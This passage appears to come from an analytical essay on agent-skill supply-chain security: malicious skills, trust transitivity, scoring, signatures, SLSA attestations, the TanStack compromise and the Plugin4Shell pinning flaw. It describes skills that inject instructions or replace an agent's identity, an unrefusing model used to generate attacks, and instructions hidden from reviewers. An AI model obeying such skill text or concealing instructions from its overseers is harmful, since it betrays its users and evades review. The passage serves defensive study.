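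High scores on familiar tests may also overstate a model's robustness. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the commonly used robustness tests could no longer show much difference between the company's latest models because their scores were already near the maximum. OpenAI therefore trained a separate model, GPT-Red, to find new attacks so that the company could fix the weaknesses before wider release. This is a sensible defence, but OpenAI could only train against the attacks that GPT-Red found.

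Skills are also a harder case than web pages. An agent summarising a web page should nearly always ignore any orders in it, and a developer can train for that. But an agent that ignores all of a skill's instructions fails at its task. It has to follow most of them and notice the one it shouldn't follow, so a good score on web pages and emails may not carry over to skills.

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, worked with skills directly, though their aim was to build a collection for testing detectors. They used a language model, altered so that it would not refuse, to create malicious skills disguised with the names, descriptions and structure of ordinary ones. They then loaded each skill into OpenCode, a coding agent, inside a sandbox and gave the agent a request that matched the skill's advertised purpose. They kept the skill if the intended behaviour occurred. If it did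 not, the model could rewrite the skill up to three times.

| Where the malicious part was | Share of candidates that passed |
|---|---|
| In code | 94.5% |
| Split between instructions and code | 91.9% |
| In instructions, asking for an action such as stealing files | 88.2% |
| In instructions, aimed at the agent's role, goals or answers | 72.0% |

For attacks made only of instructions, a candidate also passed if the agent recognised the attack and refused, because the refusal showed that the skill contained one. The rate at which the agent obeyed was therefore lower than the last two figures by an unknown amount. The difference between those two figures is also hard to interpret. An agent that sends a file leaves a clear record, but a change of goal shows only in what the agent writes, which a second model had to judge.

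The figure for code is easier to interpret. An agent that used the skill for an ordinary request usually triggered the malicious code too. None of the three answers helps much against such code, because they concern only the text that the agent reads.

Guo and colleagues also collected 703 malicious skills that attackers had published. In 86.3% of them, the attackers claimed that the agent had to install another program before using the skill, and that program was malware. One such skill was disguised as a helper for a well-known office suite, and the agent mistook the requirement for ordinary guidance and complied. About four fifths of the collection came from two accounts, so the 86.3% figure mostly reflects the habits of a few attackers.

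Still, this attack is a problem for the idea that a skill has standing for its task. Installing a required program looks like part of the task, and many legitimate skills require one, whereas a careful agent would at least have found it odd to be told to read the calendar. If Ana's firm adopts the third answer, it needs a further rule requiring a principal's approval for some actions, even when they plainly serve the task. Installing more software should be among them, since it brings in another supplier that nobody at the firm has chosen.

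### Skills that rewrite the agent's identity

A few of the published skills took a newer approach and targeted the agent itself, including its identity and the order in which it ranks instructions, rather than the computer it ran on. Guo and colleagues built more examples for their collection, including some that replaced the agent's role with another persona and others that covertly redirected its task to a different goal. Direct orders to disregard earlier instructions were the hardest kind to get working; 63.3% of them passed, compared with 68.9% of the attempts to redirect the agent's goal.

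Such a skill can do more damage than one with a single bad instruction. The instruction "Also read the calendar" leads to one unwanted action, which Ana might notice. If the skill instead made the agent believe that it was itself the firm's finance director, the agent might read every later message differently, including Ana's, and regard the 500-euro limit as a rule for junior staff.

Under any of the three answers, a supplier has no good claim to give the agent a new identity. Reading invoices doesn't require one, and a skill that is only information cannot assign one. The case is less clear if the firm has given the skill the firm's own authority, because Anthropic does let operators give Claude a persona. But even an operator cannot use a persona to make Claude work against its users' basic interests.

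Under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, the application assigns each message its role, so the model cannot change a message's rank, and lower-ranking text should not affect how the model interprets higher principles. A model may still break this rule. A skill can lead an agent to act as if it were the finance director, but this does not give the agent the director's permissions in the firm's payment system.

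## Whether trust passes from one party to the next

Ana lets the agent handle her invoices because she expects it to look after the firm's money. The agent uses a skill written by someone she doesn't know, and that person chose a software package to extract the payment details. Ana has never heard of the package's author. Does she still trust that author, through the agent and the skill? The answer depends on what trust is, and it affects what her firm should check.

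### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

To *trust* someone is to act on the assumption that they will respect one's interests, while remaining open to the risk that they will not. This definition follows *Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013), a paper on trust in online systems. The risk is essential. In an example the paper borrows from Helen Nissenbaum, a visitor may feel safe in a room with a psychopath who is shackled to the wall, but not because she trusts him. People need trust where they lack certainty, so it substitutes for knowledge. For a program, Christianson allows "believes" to mean "is authorised to act as if". In that sense, Ana's agent trusts the currency service if the firm lets the agent pay invoices using the service's rates.

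*Reliance* is weaker than trust. One party relies on another if it needs the other's work to get something done, even if it can check that work. In Christianson's example, Bob issues security certificates for software after Carol has run the required tests. Alice needs a certificate, so she relies on them both. But the tests are public, so if she has the skill, she can repeat them and find out whether Bob acted correctly. Alice can also trust Bob without relying on him, as when she lets him do a job she could easily have done herself.

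*Trustworthiness* is a quality of the other party, and trusting someone is different from believing they have it. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, illustrates the difference with an old rope. Most people would refuse to climb out of a third-floor window on the rope in a fire drill. In a real fire they might well use it, although their opinion of the rope hasn't changed. Alice may trust a supplier she has doubts about because she has no alternative, or because an insurer will cover the loss. Christianson acknowledges that some philosophers and computer scientists define trust as belief in trustworthiness. The distinction is worth keeping for installed software because people often install things they have doubts about.

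Trust is also specific to a purpose. *Trusting in Computer Systems* (Harbison, 1997) describes a finance officer who is honest but sometimes makes mistakes in his figures. His employer trusts him not to falsify the accounts, but does not trust the accounts to be accurate. Ana could be in the same position with the skill's author, who may be honest and still mistype a digit.

### The inference, premise by premise

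A relation is *transitive* if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "Taller than" is transitive because if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C. Trust would be transitive if A trusted C whenever A trusted B and B trusted C.

The inference that A trusts C because A trusts B and B trusts C leaves out what A trusts B to do. If A trusts B to write honest software, it doesn't follow that B is good at choosing other people's software. B's trust in C also reflects B's own situation. B may have had no alternative to C, or may be able to check C's work when A cannot. A may not even know that B trusts C. Treating A as trusting C therefore exposes A to a risk from C, although A has made no decision about C.

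In *Why isn't trust transitive?*, Christianson and Harbison (1997) object to this last feature. If the inference held, B could add parties to A's set of trust assumptions without A's consent, and sometimes without A's knowledge. Christianson's later paper gives the example of Rob, whom Alice regards as a thief. If Bob decided to trust Rob, Alice would trust Rob too, and if Bob kept the decision to himself, she might find out only when her money had gone. She would have no means of *trust confinement*, or limiting the trust assumptions that a system requires of its users. For Ana's firm, the equivalent of Bob's decision is one extra line in the skill's list of dependencies.

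But an unwelcome consequence doesn't make an inference invalid, so Christianson tries to prove this one under favorable assumptions. Suppose Alice trusts Bob to be honest and competent about some matter, and knows that Bob trusts Carol about it. Carol makes a statement to Alice. If Bob knew what Carol had said, he would believe it. Alice considers Bob competent, so she accepts whatever he would believe. Therefore Alice should believe Carol.

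The argument never uses the premise that Bob is honest, which is a sign that it is flawed. The mistake is to suppose that Bob would understand Carol's message as Alice does. In Christianson's counterexample, Carol holds a backup copy of Bob's secret key and faces a shutdown while Bob is offline. She can publish the key so that Bob keeps access to it, or destroy it so that nobody else gets it. She asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain string of characters. Bob knows this message means that Carol has destroyed the key, but Alice takes it literally and is deceived. Bob's trust in Carol was justified, and he did not betray Alice, because he never said anything to her.

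In a more ordinary case, Bob trusts Carol to service his car and Alice trusts Bob to recommend a garage. Bob recommends Carol because she has always done excellent work for him. But Carol served him so well because she is attracted to him. Alice gets a worse deal, although Bob was honest and right to trust Carol with his own car. A software supplier could also treat customers differently. The currency service might return accurate rates whenever the skill's author tests it and wrong ones to Ana's firm.

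Reliance, by contrast, does pass along the chain. If Alice needs Bob's work and Bob can't do it without Carol's, then Alice needs Carol's work, whatever she thinks of Carol. Harbison points out that this holds even if Alice hasn't agreed to the arrangement or doesn't know about it. He suspects that people who call trust transitive usually mean reliance. He also distinguishes trust from the delegation of authority, which follows its own rules.

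### The case for handing trust on

The argument for transitivity starts with the need to rely on other people's word, since nobody can inspect the remote parts of a large system. Christianson's example is a *public key*, a number that lets anyone encrypt messages to its owner or check the owner's signature. Edwina wants the key of George, whom she has never met, so she asks her local certification authority, an organisation that vouches for keys. Only George's local authority has his key. Edwina's authority trusts a central authority, which trusts George's. If trust could not pass along this chain, Edwina could not use the key she received.

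Christianson presents the example as a warning. Any client may need a key from any branch, so all the authorities have to trust one another and every client ends up trusting the entire tree. In *A non-transitive trust model for key distribution*, Herald, Clarke and Christianson therefore treat trust as non-transitive and try to reduce the risk to the individual user. But objecting to the tree doesn't get Edwina the key she needs.

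The blog post *Misunderstanding Trust* (2012) offers a different defence, arguing that the usual counterexamples fail because they change the purpose halfway, for instance from flying planes to handling guns. When the purpose stays the same, trust does pass on. Suppose passengers trust a pilot to fly the plane, and the pilot trusts a chimpanzee to fly it and takes a nap. The post accepts that the passengers are trusting the chimpanzee, since their lives depend on it. The same logic applies if an autopilot replaces the chimpanzee, though most people feel much better about that. The post explains the discomfort by saying that trust comes in degrees, which a simple yes or no leaves out.

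The passengers rely on the chimpanzee because their lives are in its hands, but this doesn't show that they trust it. They think the pilot is awake, so they have made no assumption about the chimpanzee's intentions or its flying. The post itself ends by recommending "relies on" in place of "trusts" in many cases, and that change removes most of the disagreement.

The practical problem remains, and it is serious for skills. The Windows 95 design skill described earlier brought in 1,754 packages. No user will investigate everyone who wrote them, so anyone who rejects all second-hand trust must either give up the skill or use it without any basis for trusting most of its suppliers.

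### Trust for a stated purpose

Jøsang takes the middle position that trust is "only conditionally transitive". Alice may trust Bob to look after her child, and Bob may trust Eric to fix his car, but it doesn't follow that Alice trusts Eric to do either. For trust to carry over, Bob must recommend Eric to Alice, and the chain of trust must satisfy two rules.

*Functional trust* is trust in someone to do a job, and *referral trust* is trust in someone to recommend others who can do it. For trust to pass along a chain, the last link must be functional and every earlier link must be referral. If Bob recommends a mechanic to Alice, she has to trust his judgment of mechanics, whether or not he can repair cars himself. The job at the end must also fall within the purpose of every earlier link. If Alice trusts Bob to recommend car mechanics, she can accept his suggestion of someone to change a wheel,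 but not his suggestion of a babysitter.

Christianson's garage example meets both of Jøsang's conditions. Alice trusts Bob to recommend, Bob trusts Carol to repair, the purpose is the same throughout, and Alice still gets poor service. The conditions rule out some bad inferences without making the rest safe. That may be all one can expect, and it fits a weaker claim that Christianson also discusses, that B's trust in C makes it *possible* for A to trust C but doesn't settle the matter. Bob's recommendation is one reason for Alice to trust Carol.

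Alice can decide only if she knows who is in the chain. A reader's comment under *Misunderstanding Trust* quotes cloud computing guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST says that trust is often not transitive, so a provider needs to disclose its third-party arrangements before the customer agrees. The provider should then keep to those arrangements or give enough notice of changes. Jia and colleagues found that very few skills declare their dependencies, so most fail at the first step, disclosure.

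A guarantee can replace some of this knowledge. Alice can trust a stranger if someone she has chosen agrees to bear the loss. Christianson notes that when parties underwrite one another in this way, the resulting relation is transitive. Few people who publish free skills are likely to offer such a guarantee, and who should answer for a supplier's failures is a separate question.

### How scores weaken along a chain

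Some systems express trust numerically and calculate how much remains after each step. Jøsang and Bhuiyan (2008), in *Optimal Trust Network Analysis with Subjective Logic*, represent trust as three numbers that sum to 1: belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*. With *r* good experiences and *s* bad ones, belief is *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief is *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), and the rest is uncertainty. After 18 good dealings with Bob and no bad ones, Alice's belief in him is 18/20, or 0.9, and her uncertainty is 0.1.

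*Discounting* reduces Bob's opinion of Carol according to Alice's opinion of Bob:

- belief in Carol = *b*(Alice, Bob) × *b*(Bob, Carol)
- disbelief in Carol = *b*(Alice, Bob) × *d*(Bob, Carol)
- uncertainty about Carol = *d*(Alice, Bob) + *u*(Alice, Bob) + *b*(Alice, Bob) × *u*(Bob, Carol)

If Alice distrusts Bob, his praise of Carol leaves her uncertain about Carol rather than distrustful of her. In a chain of three links, each with belief 0.9 and uncertainty 0.1, the final belief is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 and the uncertainty is 0.271. This is equivalent to a little over five good dealings of Alice's own, although each link rested on 18.

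Trust passes less well along long chains. *Trust transitivity in social networks* reports that in large networks the average trust between two parties vanishes unless a certain share of the links carry absolute trust. The tree of certification authorities avoids this only because its users trust the authorities absolutely, and so no longer count the risk of relying on them.

Several separate recommendations can raise the belief again, but only if their sources are independent. In Jøsang and Bhuiyan's example, two independent two-step chains with links of the same strength together give a belief of 0.895, compared with 0.81 for one chain. Jøsang, Marsh and Pope's *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation* gives the example of someone who asks several friends whether tomorrow will be sunny. If the friends all read the same forecast, asking one of them would have been enough. Likewise,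 if two registries list a skill and both link to the same GitHub folder, the second listing adds very little.

These formulas don't measure anything that exists independently of them. *Trust Transitivity and Conditional Belief Reasoning*, a later paper from the same line of research, concedes that all proposed formulas for passing trust along are ad hoc and that any simple one will predict human trust rather poorly. It suggests treating a recommendation as evidence about the person recommended, which is also the most sensible reading of Jøsang's conditions.

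### A trust score for skills

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, applies scoring to skills. Each skill gets four marks between 0 and 1, which the system combines as a weighted average:

| Signal | Weight | What earns a high mark |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | 0.3 | A verified author and a signature |
| Behaviour | 0.3 | An automated analysis that finds no problems |
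| Community | 0.2 | Wide use, age and good reviews |
| History | 0.2 | No past security incidents |

The system multiplies the skill's score by the lowest score among all its direct and indirect dependencies. Because neglected software accumulates unrepaired faults, the result decays by about 1% a day and halves in about 69 days. An update resets the decay, and the system reassesses all four signals. The final score falls into one of four levels: "unsigned" below 0.25, "signed" from 0.25, "community verified" from 0.50 and "formally verified" from 0.75.

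Bhardwaj proves that better evidence on any signal never lowers a skill's score. This is reasonable, since authors should not lose by improving their work, but it doesn't make the score a good guide to risk. The score is a weighted average, so strong marks compensate for weak ones. If analysis finds critical violations, a skill gets 0 for behaviour, but with full marks elsewhere it still scores 0.70, which counts as "community verified". A perfect skill that needs no changes drops to "unsigned" after 139 days, even if its signature is valid.

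Ana's case shows a worse problem. Suppose, with invented marks, that the invoice skill scores 0.86 and its weakest dependency is the package by the unknown author. The package gets 0 for provenance, 1 for behaviour, 0.5 for community and 1 for history, because nobody has reported an incident, which gives it a score of 0.60. The skill's combined score is then 0.86 × 0.60, or about 0.52, and after 30 days without an update it decays to 0.38. If the firm allowed only skills at "community verified" or above, which is Bhardwaj's example of a company policy, the agent would then have to stop using the skill.

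Then a thief takes over the author's account and publishes an update with the new account number. The analysis checks for actions that the skill shouldn't be able to perform, and changing the number adds none. If the other marks stay the same, the score returns to 0.52 and the skill is allowed again, so the malicious update has made it look safer.

Giving full marks for a clean history is also questionable. Christianson warns against a policy of trusting strangers until they misbehave, because a known cheat online can return under a new name with no incidents on record.

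### Fifty components

Multiplying by the lowest score also doesn't account for the number of dependencies. If a skill and its 49 dependencies each score 0.99, the combined score is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98, the same as with a single dependency. Bhardwaj chose the minimum partly so that a dependency shared by several others would count only once, but multiplying the scores of all the distinct dependencies would also do that.

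The number of components matters if any one of them can do harm, as it can in Ana's session. If each of the fifty has a 0.99 probability of being sound, meaning that it does its job and contains nothing hostile, and failures are independent, the probability that all fifty are sound is 0.99^50, or about 0.61. There is therefore about a 40% chance that at least one is unsound. To raise the probability for the whole set to 0.95, each component would need a probability of about 0.999. At 0.99 each, the probability that Ana's skill and its three known components are all sound is 0.96, before counting whatever those three depend on. For the 1,754 packages behind the Windows 95 skill, the chance that all are sound would be about one in 45 million.

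Real components are not independent, because one person often maintains several, and anyone who steals that person's password can compromise them all. The table keeps every component at 0.99 and varies only how the failures are connected.

| Source of the risk | Chance that all fifty are sound | Average number unsound, if any are |
|---|---|---|
| Each component separately | 0.61 | 1.3 |
| Ten maintainers with five components each; half the risk from the maintainer, half from the component | 0.74 | 1.9 |
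| Ten maintainers with five components each; all the risk from the maintainer | 0.90 | 5 |
| One maintainer for all fifty | 0.99 | 50 |

Sharing maintainers makes it more likely that every component is sound, because fewer things can go wrong independently. It doesn't reduce the expected number of unsound components, which is 0.5 in every row, so failures are rarer but each affects more components. However the components are connected, the chance that all fifty are sound is between 0.50 and 0.99.

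The advantage also depends on the 0.99 staying fixed, and an account that controls many packages is a better target than an account that controls one. If each of the ten maintainers had a 5% chance of being compromised instead of 1%, the chance of a sound set would be 0.60, slightly lower than with fifty unconnected authors. Shared maintainers also weaken the evidence for the 0.99. Five packages may all have good reviews because of one person's reputation, in which case the reviews are not independent evidence.

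### The package's author

Ana relies on the package's author, because the agent may pay the wrong person if the package picks out the wrong account number. But she does not trust the author, because she doesn't know the author exists and so has made no assumption about them. She doesn't have second-hand trust under Jøsang's conditions either. The skill's author may have had good reasons for choosing the package, but nobody recommended it to Ana, and she has never trusted the skill's author to recommend anything. The chain connecting her to the package began with a search the agent made in a public registry.

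Ana might trust whoever wrote the tools her agent uses, without needing to know their names. People can give such general consent, and a firm that lets its agent install anything has more or less done so. That firm has no trust confinement, because its consent also covers any further suppliers that its suppliers add.

The firm has better options than asking Ana to research package authors. It can approve named suppliers for a stated purpose and require a new decision when the list changes. Where it can check a supplier's result, it can keep relying on the supplier without trusting them on that point. Comparing each account number with the firm's own records before payment would catch the changed digits whether they came from the package, the skill or the scanned invoice. The firm would still be trusting the employee who entered the original number, but it chose that employee.

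## What proof of origin establishes

A firm that approves suppliers by name needs some way to tell whether a component really came from one of them. *Provenance* is evidence of where a component came from and how it was built. People often read too much into it, because they run together four separate claims about a component such as Ana's invoice skill:

- A particular author published it.
- Nobody has altered it since.
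- A known process built it from known source code.
- It does what Ana wants.

Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a thief can publish a harmful skill under their own name, and no one has to alter it afterwards. Ana mostly cares whether the skill pays the right people. She can use evidence of origin to judge that only by relying on what she already believes about the author and the process.

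### Hashes and pinned versions

If Ana's firm records the skill's hash (a short fingerprint of its contents) when someone reviews the skill, the agent can recompute the hash before each use. A match means the contents haven't changed since the review, but it is no evidence of who wrote them or whether they were any good. The recorded hash also has to come from somewhere safe, because if a registry publishes a file and its hash side by side, an intruder there can replace both.

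*Pinning* a component means fixing which version to install. Developers often pin to a version label such as "v0.30.0". According to the security blog pipebreach, this prevents accidental changes but gives little protection against an attacker who can write to the repository, because that attacker can move the label to different code. Pinning to a commit hash is stricter. A *commit* is a recorded snapshot of a project. Git, the usual tool for tracking changes to code, computes a commit's hash from the files, the previous commit, the author, the time and the author's message, so changing any of these produces a different hash.

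A pin also covers only the thing it points to. The hash of the invoice skill's folder covers the instruction to install a software package, but not the package itself, so the agent can install different code each month while the folder stays the same. Ana's firm can't pin the currency service at all, because the service runs on the supplier's machine.

### Signatures

Software produces a *digital signature* from a hash of the contents and the author's secret key, and anyone can check it with the author's public key. A valid signature shows that somebody with the secret key signed exactly these contents. It is good evidence that the contents came from the author and have not changed since they were signed, as long as only the author has the secret key.

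Ana has never heard of the author, so a signature is less useful to her. It shows that whoever signed the update also signed the version her agent first installed. That would stop someone else from reusing the skill's name, which is a danger when most skills share a name with another skill.

A repository's address is weaker evidence, because it can stay the same when someone else takes control of the repository. *Plugin4Shell*, by AIR, a company that sells security products for agent plugins, mentions takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills already in use, which affected 134,000 agents.

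If the author of Ana's skill signed every version, a signature check would stop some of the possible updates:

| How the account number changed | Valid signature? | New number correct? |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder edited the file on the registry | No | No |
| A thief took over the author's account, but not the key | No | No |
| A thief took over both the account and the key | Yes | No |
| The author mistyped a digit | Yes | No |
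| The payee changed banks | Yes | Yes |

The check works when the attacker lacks the key. It can't distinguish a thief who has the key from an honest author, or a typing error from a real change of bank. If the registry signs on behalf of whoever is logged in, an attacker can get a valid signature by stealing an account. Pinning the old version would block every update in the table, including the correct one.

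### Build attestations

Most software packages go through a build, in which a program turns human-readable source code into an installable file. An intruder can tamper with the build without changing the source code. An *attestation* is a signed statement about a component, and a build attestation typically identifies the repository, the build system and the procedure that produced the file.

The project SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) maintains a standard for such evidence. SLSA's *Security levels* grades builds as follows:

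| Build level | What it requires | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Provenance showing how the package was built | Mistakes and poor documentation |
| 2 | Signed provenance, generated by a hosted build platform | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build |

Level 1 provenance helps catch mistakes, but SLSA's *Build* says it is trivial to forge. At Level 2, the build platform signs the provenance. At Level 3, the platform must also prevent builds from interfering with one another or accessing the signing key.

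These levels matter less for skills than for packages, because a skill is a folder of text that needs little or no building. Somebody installing a skill would rather know who changed the text and whether anyone reviewed the change. Version 1.2 of the standard has a Source Track that records which identities were involved in a change and whether the project's review rules were met. If a firm refused any update without that evidence, a thief with the author's password would still have to get the change past a reviewer. But many skills presumably have one author and no reviewer.

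### Bills of materials

A *software bill of materials* lists the parts in a piece of software, usually with each part's version and supplier. A build attestation may not cover these parts, and a faithful build of clean source code can still include a compromised dependency. A bill of materials for an AI system also lists models and their training data. One for an agent would also need to list skills and outside services.

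The bill of materials for Ana's skill would list the text-recognition model, the package and the currency service, along with everything they depend on. Her firm could check the downloaded model and the package against the hashes in the bill. The bill could give little more than a name and an address for the currency service.

A bill of materials does not support any of the four claims by itself, but it identifies the components that should be subject to the same four questions. Whoever compiles it can leave components out, and would usually have to reconstruct the list because few skills declare their dependencies. If an agent installs components while it works, a list made before release may be incomplete after the first task, so the agent's software would have to add an entry at every installation.

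### The TanStack compromise

TanStack is an open-source project that publishes JavaScript libraries for building web applications. One of its packages has more than 12 million downloads a week, according to the security company Socket. On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), which summarizes the project's postmortem.

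The attacker first proposed a change to the project, as anyone can with open-source software. An automated check at TanStack ran code from proposed changes with the project's own privileges, which made the check a confused deputy, much like Hardy's compiler. The attacker's code used those privileges to plant altered files in a *cache*, a store of files that later jobs reuse to save time.

When TanStack's genuine release job ran, it loaded the altered files and ran the attacker's code, which copied a temporary token that the job used to prove its identity. With that token, the attacker could publish packages as TanStack and have them signed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* quotes the project's statement that "no npm tokens were stolen", which refers to the project's own credentials for publishing to the npm registry.

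The malicious packages therefore came with valid attestations, which named the correct repository, build system and release procedure. According to SLSA, the attestations were accurate. Anyone who checked them would have found no difference between them and the ones on TanStack's legitimate packages.

The packages contained credential-stealing software. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from UiPath, an automation company, and Mistral AI, which makes language models. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was among the companies affected downstream. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the damage was limited to the company's GitHub environment and that nobody gained unauthorised access to customers' production systems.

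### Which level the packages had

According to the security company StepSecurity and several other reports, the packages carried valid attestations at SLSA Build Level 3. If so, the highest build level failed to stop an attack during the build, the kind it is supposed to prevent.

The SLSA project replied that the signatures were valid but the platform behind them did not meet Level 3. The provenance built into npm reaches Level 2. Level 3 also requires the platform to isolate builds from one another, and the attack broke three of its rules: a build must not be able to plant false entries in a cache that another build uses, access the platform's secrets (such as its signing key), or influence the environment of a later build. On a Level 3 platform, the altered files would not have reached the release job.

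SLSA has an interest in defending its own top level, but the correction seems right. The attack depended on a shared cache, and the written standard forbids sharing one in that way. However, the claim that Level 3 would have stopped the attack applies only to the shared-cache route. The unsafe check on proposed changes falls outside SLSA's scope, and SLSA acknowledges that attackers also exploit this mistake in other ways, such as to steal publishing credentials.

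The mix-up also shows that a valid signature is not enough to establish the level, which depends on how the build platform works. A firm that wants Level 3 has to find out which platform built the package and whether that platform qualifies.

According to SLSA, moving from Level 2 to Level 3 also shifts the firm's trust from each developer who can influence the build to the platform. On GitHub, developers currently reach Level 3 by using a shared build procedure that they did not write, so the firm has to trust whoever controls that procedure. This is probably an improvement, since fewer people can do damage.

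No build level can establish that the source code is not malicious. Level 3 supports the claim that the platform faithfully built the package from its source, but if the source is malicious, the package will be too. StepSecurity made much the same point when it said that provenance confirms which pipeline produced a package but not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended. The two organisations agree on this, which matters more than their disagreement about the level.

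Stricter checking of the attestations wouldn't have helped either. The malicious packages would have passed even if a firm had required TanStack's packages to come from TanStack's usual repository and release procedure. SLSA suggests looking at other evidence. Both release jobs that published malicious packages had ended in failure because TanStack's own tests failed, but the attacker had already used the token. An alert for packages published from failed jobs could have exposed the attack within minutes.

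An independent party could also have rebuilt the package from the same source on its own machines. If the build was *reproducible*, meaning that the same source always produces the same file, the rebuilt copy would have differed from the malicious one. This check detects tampering that happens during the build, as it did here. If a thief had put the malicious code in the source, both copies would have contained it and matched.

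### Plugin4Shell

The TanStack attestations were accurate but still misled people. In September 2026, the company AIR reported a different kind of flaw, in which the agent had a reliable hash but never compared it with anything. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell and found it in four coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

A plugin marketplace can pin each plugin to the hash of a commit that somebody has reviewed. The agents asked Git for that commit but did not check what they received. Git lets developers give a *branch*, a separate line of work in a repository, almost any name, including one that looks exactly like a commit hash. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Git prefers the branch when a name could refer to either. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could therefore make the agent install different code but report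 a clean installation of the pinned version. Gemini CLI fetched the right commit, but a clash over another name could then cause a different commit to replace it. The fix is for the agent to check which commit it received and stop if it differs from the pinned one.

The user didn't have to do anything, but the attacker needed control of the plugin's repository, for example by stealing a maintainer's account or being the maintainer. AIR notes that a marketplace could block the branch trick by accepting only plugins from hosts that reject branch names resembling hashes, which in effect means GitHub. For the three agents other than Gemini CLI, the trick therefore seems to have required a plugin hosted outside GitHub. AIR's headline figure of "millions of agents affected" is best read as the number running flawed software, and an attacker could probably have reached far fewer.

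The vendors responded very differently. AIR had told all four in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on September 27:

- **Anthropic** fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, dated June 16, and confirmed this to AIR the next day. The release notes don't mention it.
- **OpenAI** fixed it in Codex 0.146.0, and the public list of changes names the new check. AIR verified the repair on August 12.
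- **Microsoft**, which owns GitHub, had released no fix for Copilot that AIR or Digital Matters could find. GitHub's documentation still described a pinned installation as immune to changes in branches.
- **Google** said that it would not repair Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. It had moved consumer users to a successor in June.

As of September 18, none of the four had published a security advisory, and the flaw had no number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A firm that relies on release notes to decide when to update would have had no reason to update Claude Code quickly.

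Plugin4Shell doesn't weaken the case for hashes, because the pinned hash still identified the reviewed code, and checking the delivered code against it would have exposed the substitution. But a pin in a marketplace's catalogue protects users only if the agent's software makes that check. For this reason, AIR argues that a marketplace cannot fully solve the problem and that the fix has to be made in the agent.

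### What provenance is still good for

Provenance can help against impostors. In a *dependency confusion* attack, somebody registers a package under a name that a company's software expects, hoping the software will fetch it instead of the genuine one. According to SLSA, Level 2 provenance is effective against this attack because the impostor can't produce an attestation from the genuine project's repository. However, the company has to check that the attestation is from that particular repository, since an impostor can easily get a valid attestation for a repository of their own.

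Provenance can protect against impersonation of a supplier somebody has already chosen, but it gives little help in choosing one. TanStack's users know which repository its packages should come from. But Ana's agent searched a registry for anything that could read invoices, so it had no particular author in mind for someone to impersonate.

Checking also takes work, and SLSA notes that few organisations can verify every attestation behind all their dependencies. It proposes that a trusted verifier check them and sign a single summary, which would save a great deal of effort for a skill with a long chain of packages behind it. The firm would then be relying on the verifier's judgement of other people's software, which is what Jøsang calls referral trust.

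Provenance plausibly speeds up recalls, though it did not speed up detection in the TanStack case. According to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack*, an outside researcher detected the attack within 20 to 26 minutes. The maintainers marked the compromised versions as unsafe within the hour, and npm removed the files that evening. Even short delays matter because the most popular package, with 12 million downloads a week, averages about 24,000 every 20 minutes, though many of those would have been older, pinned versions.

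Records of origin become useful once someone has reported a compromise. According to the GitHub Advisory Database, any machine that had installed an affected version on May 11 should be considered compromised. A firm with an accurate bill of materials for each machine can search for the 84 affected versions and replace the passwords on the machines that had them. If its agents install packages without keeping a list, the firm has to examine every machine or assume that all of them are compromised.

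Proof of origin also helps investigators. The TanStack attestations pointed to the project's own release procedure, which narrowed the search to a few jobs and the files they had loaded. Without the attestations, investigators might have wasted time on a natural first suspicion, that someone had stolen a maintainer's password.

Ana's firm could use the same kind of evidence after the 480 euros had gone. A signed update with a recorded hash would show which version introduced the new account number and whose key had signed it. The firm could then find every payment the agent had made with that version and ask the bank to stop any still pending. It would still have to ask the author whether they had signed the update themselves.

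## What vetting a component establishes

A signature on the invoice skill can help Ana's firm identify its publisher, but a properly signed skill can still steal. *Vetting* is a judgement by a registry, a scanner or a human reviewer about a component's behaviour and its supplier's intent. Some components are *malicious*, meaning they do harm because their supplier wants them to. Others are only *vulnerable*, meaning they have a weakness that somebody else could exploit, such as a password left in the text.

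### How scanners and reviewers examine a skill

*Pattern scanning* searches a component's files for text that often appears in attacks. For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu and colleagues searched for commands that download a script and immediately run it, code that collects passwords, and text encoded so that people can't read it. The method is quick and uses few resources, but the same line can be harmless in one skill and malicious in another. Code that reads the passwords stored on a machine may be stealing them, or it may need them to deploy a website. An attacker can also avoid suspicious code by asking the agent in ordinary prose to do the same thing. In the skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed were malicious, 84% of the individual faults were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% were in program code.

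The VirusTotal service scans each file with about seventy antivirus engines and looks up the reputation of web addresses, so it is best at recognising malware that somebody has already reported.

A language model can instead read the whole skill and compare it with its description. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for controlling Roku streaming devices. ClawHub's automated review marked the skill as suspicious because it also accepted commands through the messaging service Telegram without properly disclosing this. The skill's author was a known maintainer of OpenClaw, the agent that ClawHub serves, and seems to have meant no harm.

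A reviewing model sees only the skill's files, which the supplier wrote. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), which analyzed 35,878 skills, reports that some attackers also hide the important text. They can put instructions in a comment or in invisible characters, which the agent's model will read but a person viewing the formatted page won't see. But concealment seems to make an attack less reliable. Among the skills that Guo and colleagues generated for MalSkillBench, 62.5% of those with covertly encoded instructions passed the sandbox check described earlier, compared with 89.7% of those that disguised the attack as the skill's whole purpose.

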